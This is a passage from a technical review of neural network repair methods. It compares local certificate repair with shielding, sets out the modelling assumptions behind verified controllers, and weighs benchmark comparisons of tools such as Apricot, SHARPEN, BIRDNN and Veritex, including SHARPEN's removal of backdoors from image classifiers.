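| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 to 54 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 28 to 29 |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 | 83 to 86 |

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Full retraining succeeded in three, each with only one new obstacle, and in those cases local repair was on average 17.3 times as fast. The speedup ranged from 3.5 times on the mountain car to 26 times on B2. The test doesn't show how full retraining would perform if it started from the existing controller.

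The first repairs on the mountain car and the pendulum took longest because they needed the third stage. Later repairs on these benchmarks reused the new local certificate and needed only the linear program. When repairs started again from the original certificate, neither of the first two stages worked on them. Repair also depended on the size of the box. At 60% of the default margin, every stage failed, and at 140%, the mountain car and the pendulum needed local retraining again. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than that of the original controller, which had no proof of safety around the new obstacles.

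Lv and colleagues also compared their local repair method with shielding, in which a monitor checks the controller's actions as the system runs and replaces dangerous ones. Over 200 runs on B1 with three obstacles, local repair took 96 seconds of computing and succeeded every time, while shielding took 573 seconds and succeeded in 97% of runs.

Whether repair or shielding takes less computing time depends on how often the system meets the obstacle. Shielding adds computation to every run, while a repair takes the same amount however often the system uses it. Judging by the published totals, repair takes less time overall after somewhere between 33 and 180 runs, depending on the benchmark. Shielding is therefore the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears. It can also act immediately, whereas the first repair on the pendulum took more than 15 minutes.

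### What the proofs assume about the surroundings

ReachECO's guarantees cover only controllers with one action per cell, so they don't apply to an ordinary ReLU network. Local certificate repair accepts ordinary networks, as long as the controller, the certificate and the system's motion all have a known limit on how fast they can change. But it checks the state only when the controller acts, so a fast vehicle could clip the corner of an obstacle between two checks without violating the certificate's conditions. ReachECO also checks the motion between actions.

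Both methods take the equations of motion as given. In ReachECO's cruise control test, braking can reduce the closing speed at up to 100 m/s², about ten times what a real car achieves. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the modelled car needs 2 metres to avoid a collision, while a real car would need about 20. The proof also assumes that the vehicle in front never brakes. The corresponding ARCH-COMP benchmark lets the front car brake but covers only five seconds.

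To model a robot dog, cersyve's developers used a neural network rather than equations. The network was trained to imitate how the robot moves under its controller. The α,β-CROWN team took a similar approach in its drone benchmark.

Small changes to the model can reverse a result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time. A fourth, Immrax, assumes that the controller adjusts its action continuously instead of holding it between decisions, and under that assumption the pendulum arrives too late. In another benchmark, a controller advises pilots to climb or descend, and the pilot's acceleration can vary. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the worst.

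A verifier can allow for some of this uncertainty by proving the property for a range of possible motions. One ARCH-COMP benchmark, a simple model of a car, includes a small unknown disturbance in its acceleration. Lv and colleagues do not model sensor errors or differences between the model and the real system, but they suggest enlarging the unsafe region when the error has a known limit.

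## How well do repair methods work when compared?

When researchers have tested several repair methods on the same networks, no method has performed best on every measure. Methods that correct many errors tend to introduce many new ones, and a method that works on a small network often fails on a large one. The broadest comparison, from December 2025, left out most of the tools described in the last three sections. The evidence for those tools still comes mainly from tests designed by their own developers or by the developers of rival tools.

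### What should a comparison measure?

The obvious measure of a repair method is the share of known faults it corrects. A method could memorise the inputs that cause those faults, so a test should also include similar faults it has not seen. Drawdown measures the net loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it is zero if a repair corrects ten of them and breaks ten others.

A repair can make a network fail on inputs it previously got right, and these new faults should be counted separately. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diagnostic system that, after a repair, may fail on cases where doctors have learned to trust it. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid such faults in a network trained on a company's car images.

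The other two measures are time and whether the method proves anything. Here is an invented example with 50 known faults, 50 similar ones and 1,000 ordinary inputs, of which the network originally got 900 right:

| Measure | Method P (invented) | Method Q (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults fixed | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Similar faults fixed | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Ordinary inputs: newly right / newly wrong | 2 / 12 | 28 / 30 |
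| Drawdown | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |
| Time | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Proof | For the 50 known faults | None |

P is better for someone who must correct 50 particular inputs, and Q is better for someone who expects more faults of the same kind. Q also has the lower drawdown, although it breaks more than twice as many ordinary inputs. To combine these results into one score, a researcher would have to decide how many new errors to accept for each corrected one.

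### Sixteen methods on five networks

You and colleagues wanted to address two reasons why companies rarely use repair methods, which they knew from earlier interviews. Practitioners distrusted the published results, partly because some researchers had used test data during the repair, and they feared damage to other properties. The researchers collected 36 methods, dropped one for its age and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them, and tested the remaining 16:

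- Six retrain the whole network: Apricot, Editable Training, FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD and HybridRepair. Apricot, for example, trains 20 extra networks on parts of the data and moves the weights towards those of the networks that give the right answer.
- Two work on chosen layers: 3M-DNN and REASSURE.
- Eight look for the neurons or weights responsible for the errors and adjust only those: Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover, I-REPAIR, DISTRREP, GenMuNN, VERE and INNER.

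The five networks were image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers. They covered handwritten digits (MNIST), faces (UTKFace), small photographs (CIFAR-10), a mix of colour and greyscale versions of those photographs (CIFAR-10S), and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The researchers used separate images for repair, choosing settings and the final test, and repeated each run three times.

Of the 80 combinations of method and network, 17 gave no usable result. In five, the repair cut accuracy by more than 10%. In two, the method failed to run properly, and in ten it did not suit the network or the data. Eight methods worked on all five networks. These are the averages for the three groups:

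| What the method changes | Original errors fixed | Relative change in accuracy | New errors, as a share of all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Chosen layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Chosen neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

The first column counts errors on test images that the methods had not seen, so it measures generalisation. A point repair that corrects every image it was given to repair can still score close to zero. Only 11 of the 63 usable results fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those came from methods that retrain the whole network.

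Editable Training hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-10S because it broke almost as many predictions as it fixed. The network had been wrong on roughly a third of the test images, and Editable Training fixed 36.5% of these errors, or about 12.6% of all test images. It also introduced errors on about 12.4% of all test images. GenMuNN fixed nothing and broke nothing on four of the five networks, and it took 52 hours on one of those four.

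You et al. used statistical tests to sort the methods into groups for each measure, labelling the best group "a". A method with two or more letters fits more than one group.

| Method | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Robustness to attack | Fairness | Few new errors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | ab | a | a | a | ef | g |
| HUDD | a | a | g | a | e | e |
| Editable Training | b | a | a | e | g | g |
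| INNER | gh | b | bce | a | g | c |
| REASSURE | g | d | ef | – | c | a |
| GenMuNN | c | f | e | f | a | f |

No method was consistently in the top group. Apricot came closest, but its results varied widely. It fixed about 74% of the errors on handwritten digits but 2.6% on CIFAR-10S, and it ruined the ImageNet network. It took 227 hours on CIFAR-10 and almost 14 hours on the digits, where HUDD took about a minute.

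FSGMix, GenMuNN and VERE never lowered accuracy, but GenMuNN usually changed nothing and VERE ran on only one network. FSGMix raised accuracy every time, but by less than 0.3%.

Results generally got worse on the more complex networks. Arachne, for instance, fixed 12.7% of the errors on digits but 0.34% on ImageNet. You et al. attribute the decline to the complexity of the networks, but other factors may have contributed, because the images, the number of classes and the starting accuracy also changed.

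The researchers also tried to reduce the side effects by running the original and repaired networks together and combining their answers, for example by averaging their confidence. When Apricot had repaired the face network, this reduced new errors, unfairness and successful attacks while keeping accuracy fairly high. But a user would have to run both networks, and a proof about the repaired one would not cover the combination.

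REASSURE was the only tool from the last three sections among the final 16. SpecRepair, Provable Repair, APRNN and Veritex (Yang and colleagues' tool for retraining on whole unsafe regions) were among the 36 methods but not the final 16. The study defines a fault as a misclassified image, so it does not show which method is best at repairing a safety property.

### The earlier comparison in AIREPAIR

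Song, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *AIREPAIR*, made an earlier attempt to compare methods on one platform. They used five methods, 11 networks and four datasets, but no method ran on all 11 networks. Apricot, DeepRepair and DL2 ran on eight image classifiers, and DeepState and RNNRepair ran on three recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the eight classifiers:

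| Network | Accuracy before | Apricot | DeepRepair | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 94.42% | −3.40 | −4.14 | −1.95 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 44.16% | +13.74 | +21.42 | +1.17 |
| MNIST | 99.45% | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.20% | +0.61 | +0.47 | +0.28 |

DL2 did best on a second measure, the share of predictions that obey a logical rule about related classes. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, DL2 raised this share by 5.4 to 9.6 points, while DeepRepair lowered it by 8.8 to 12.8 points. Two of DL2's other results on this measure can't be right as printed, because they add 2.55 and 6.27 points to shares that started at 99.96% and 100%. On the recurrent networks, DeepState raised accuracy by at most 0.19 points and RNNRepair lowered it slightly.

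Song and colleagues conclude that no single repair method is best and that the methods complement one another. Their data show that different methods do best on different networks and measures, but not whether the methods correct different inputs. There is more direct evidence in a study by You and colleagues, where HybridRepair and Apricot fixed largely separate sets of images.

AIREPAIR's results also suggested that networks with low accuracy are easier to repair. Apricot's poor result on CIFAR-10S, where the network started at 65.5% accuracy, counts against this as a general rule. The large gains on CIFAR-100 may come partly from ordinary further training of networks that had not learned the task well.

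### Repair guided by Shapley values

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which uses Shapley values to find the neurons to repair. These values, which König used to divide credit among verifiers, here measure how much each neuron contributes to the network's output. Exact values would take too long to compute, so SHARPEN estimates them in one backward pass.

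One of SHARPEN's tasks is to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a small square of pixels that makes the network choose the attacker's class. SHARPEN runs the same triggered image through the faulty network and a clean version to find first the layers and then the neurons whose contributions differ most. It then tries random changes to those neurons' weights and uses the best ones to guide the next round. This search needs no gradients, so it does not depend on ReLU. In the backdoor tests, however, the clean version was the network from before the attack, which a victim may not have.

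Choosing the right neurons mattered. In one test, SHARPEN cut a backdoor's success rate by 99%, while the same search on randomly chosen neurons cut it by 0.5%.

Sun and colleagues chose different rivals for different tasks. For backdoors and adversarial examples they used CARE, AI-Lancet, I-REPAIR, APRNN and INNER, plus one specialised method for each task. For unfair decisions they used CARE, Provable Repair, IDNN and ADF. They scored each method by the percentage reduction in the fault plus the percentage change in accuracy:

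| Task | SHARPEN's average score | Best rival's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, VGG13 | 97.77 | 93.15 (APRNN) |
| Backdoors, ResNet18 | 104.60 | 94.04 (INNER) |
| Backdoors, VGG16 | 86.61 | 83.13 (APRNN) |
| Adversarial examples | 96.89 | 91.11 (CARE) |
| Unfairness | 76.21 | 64.39 (IDNN) |

SHARPEN was also the fastest at removing backdoors, averaging 80 seconds against 486 for INNER and 13,655 for CARE. But another method scored higher in five of the nine backdoor tests. One of those five results must be wrong, because INNER's listed accuracy gain of 19.86% would raise a network's accuracy from 86.89% to more than 100%.

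Methods with similar scores can also have very different side effects. On one VGG16 backdoor, APRNN removed 88.2% of the attack's success and lost 0.1% of accuracy, while SHARPEN removed 99.8% and lost 11.3%, yet they scored 88.11 and 88.54. When the researchers replaced SHARPEN's search method with RACOS, unfairness fell by 87.4% instead of 78.1%, and accuracy fell by 3.0% instead of 1.8%. RACOS scores higher on their own formula, 84.4 to 76.2, but they prefer the original search because it preserves more accuracy.

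The adversarial test used images made to fool the original network, so it doesn't measure how well the repaired network would withstand new attacks. SHARPEN also doesn't prove that the repaired network would withstand them.

### Repair by imitation

To repair a fault, BIRDNN starts from nearby inputs that the network handles correctly. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. The first gives each counterexample a new target output, usually the average of the closest correct outputs, and retrains the network. The second finds the neurons whose values differ most between good and bad inputs, then searches for better weights for those neurons.

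They tested BIRDNN on three ACAS Xu networks. For retraining, the rival was Veritex, and for adjusting neurons it was CARE. These are the times in seconds:

| Network | Veritex | BIRDNN, retraining | CARE | BIRDNN, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3,3 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 201 | 16.8 |
| N1,9 | 11,251* | 175 | 370 | 16.7 |
| N2,9 | 2,167 | 87 | 198 | 16.0 |

Both versions of BIRDNN corrected all the test counterexamples and lost no accuracy on the test samples. Veritex did equally well, and CARE corrected at least 99.35% of the counterexamples. The asterisk marks a run in which Veritex exceeded the three-hour limit. Liang and colleagues substituted the time that Veritex's developers had published, so the times in that comparison were not measured on the same machine. Provable Repair could repair only the last layer of N2,9, which took 20.5 seconds, about the same as BIRDNN.

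BIRDNN is faster than Veritex partly because it does less. Veritex calculates the exact unsafe region, while BIRDNN works from random samples and gives only a statistical guarantee. Suppose a share q of the inputs was right before the repair, and the repair fixes a share u of the wrong ones and breaks a share v of the right ones. A random input is then right with probability

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u.

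With q = 0.9, u = 0.95 and v = 0.01, that is 98.6%. Even if a repair fixes all 10,000 randomly chosen counterexamples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.03% of such inputs still fail. Liang and colleagues leave a provable version to future work.

### Is there a shared competition for repair?

Repair appears to have no competition like VNN-COMP, which awards points only for proofs and counterexamples, according to Ladner and colleagues. One web search for a repair competition and three searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none. These few searches could have missed a small or very new contest.

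Shared benchmarks do exist for a related problem, mistakes in a network's design or training settings. In *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues assembled 25 artificial faults and nine real ones from questions programmers had posted online. Each has a known correct fix, so researchers can measure how much of the possible improvement a tool achieves. They compared a dedicated repair tool, AutoTrainer, with two general optimisers and random search. In the 52 cases that all four could handle, the optimisers found a significant improvement in 36 and 35, random search in 33 and AutoTrainer in 27. Without random search as a baseline, AutoTrainer could have looked much more useful. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) describes a later benchmark that also combines artificial and real faults, and adds alternative correct fixes for the real ones.

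### Why can't results from separate papers be ranked together?

The word "fault" can refer to very different things in different studies. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method for transformers fixed 74.7% of faults on average, against 17.1% for Arachne. But it counts only one kind of misclassification at a time, such as images of one class that the network mistakes for another. Each test had between 8 and 42 such images, so a single image could change a test's result by up to 12.5 percentage points. In contrast, You et al. count every error on thousands of test images.

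How well a repair method works depends just as much on the network. CARE corrected nearly all the counterexamples on ACAS Xu. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, it cut the success of backdoors by about 98% in VGG13 but by less than 2% in VGG16.

Side effects are also hard to compare. Song and colleagues report accuracy changes in percentage points, while You and colleagues report relative changes. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), which studies language models that write code, reports changes in BLEU, a score for how closely two texts match. These changes can't be converted into drawdown. Even for one tool on one family of networks, results can depend on how the test is designed. Provable Repair lost 0.01% of accuracy on ACAS Xu in Liang and colleagues' tests, but changed most of the advisories in Chi and colleagues' tests.

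Researchers also choose which methods to compare with their own and usually run them with default settings, which may not suit the new task. Running times are hard to interpret without knowing what each method guarantees. A fair comparison of BIRDNN and Veritex would include running a verifier on every repaired network and adding the verification time to the repair time.
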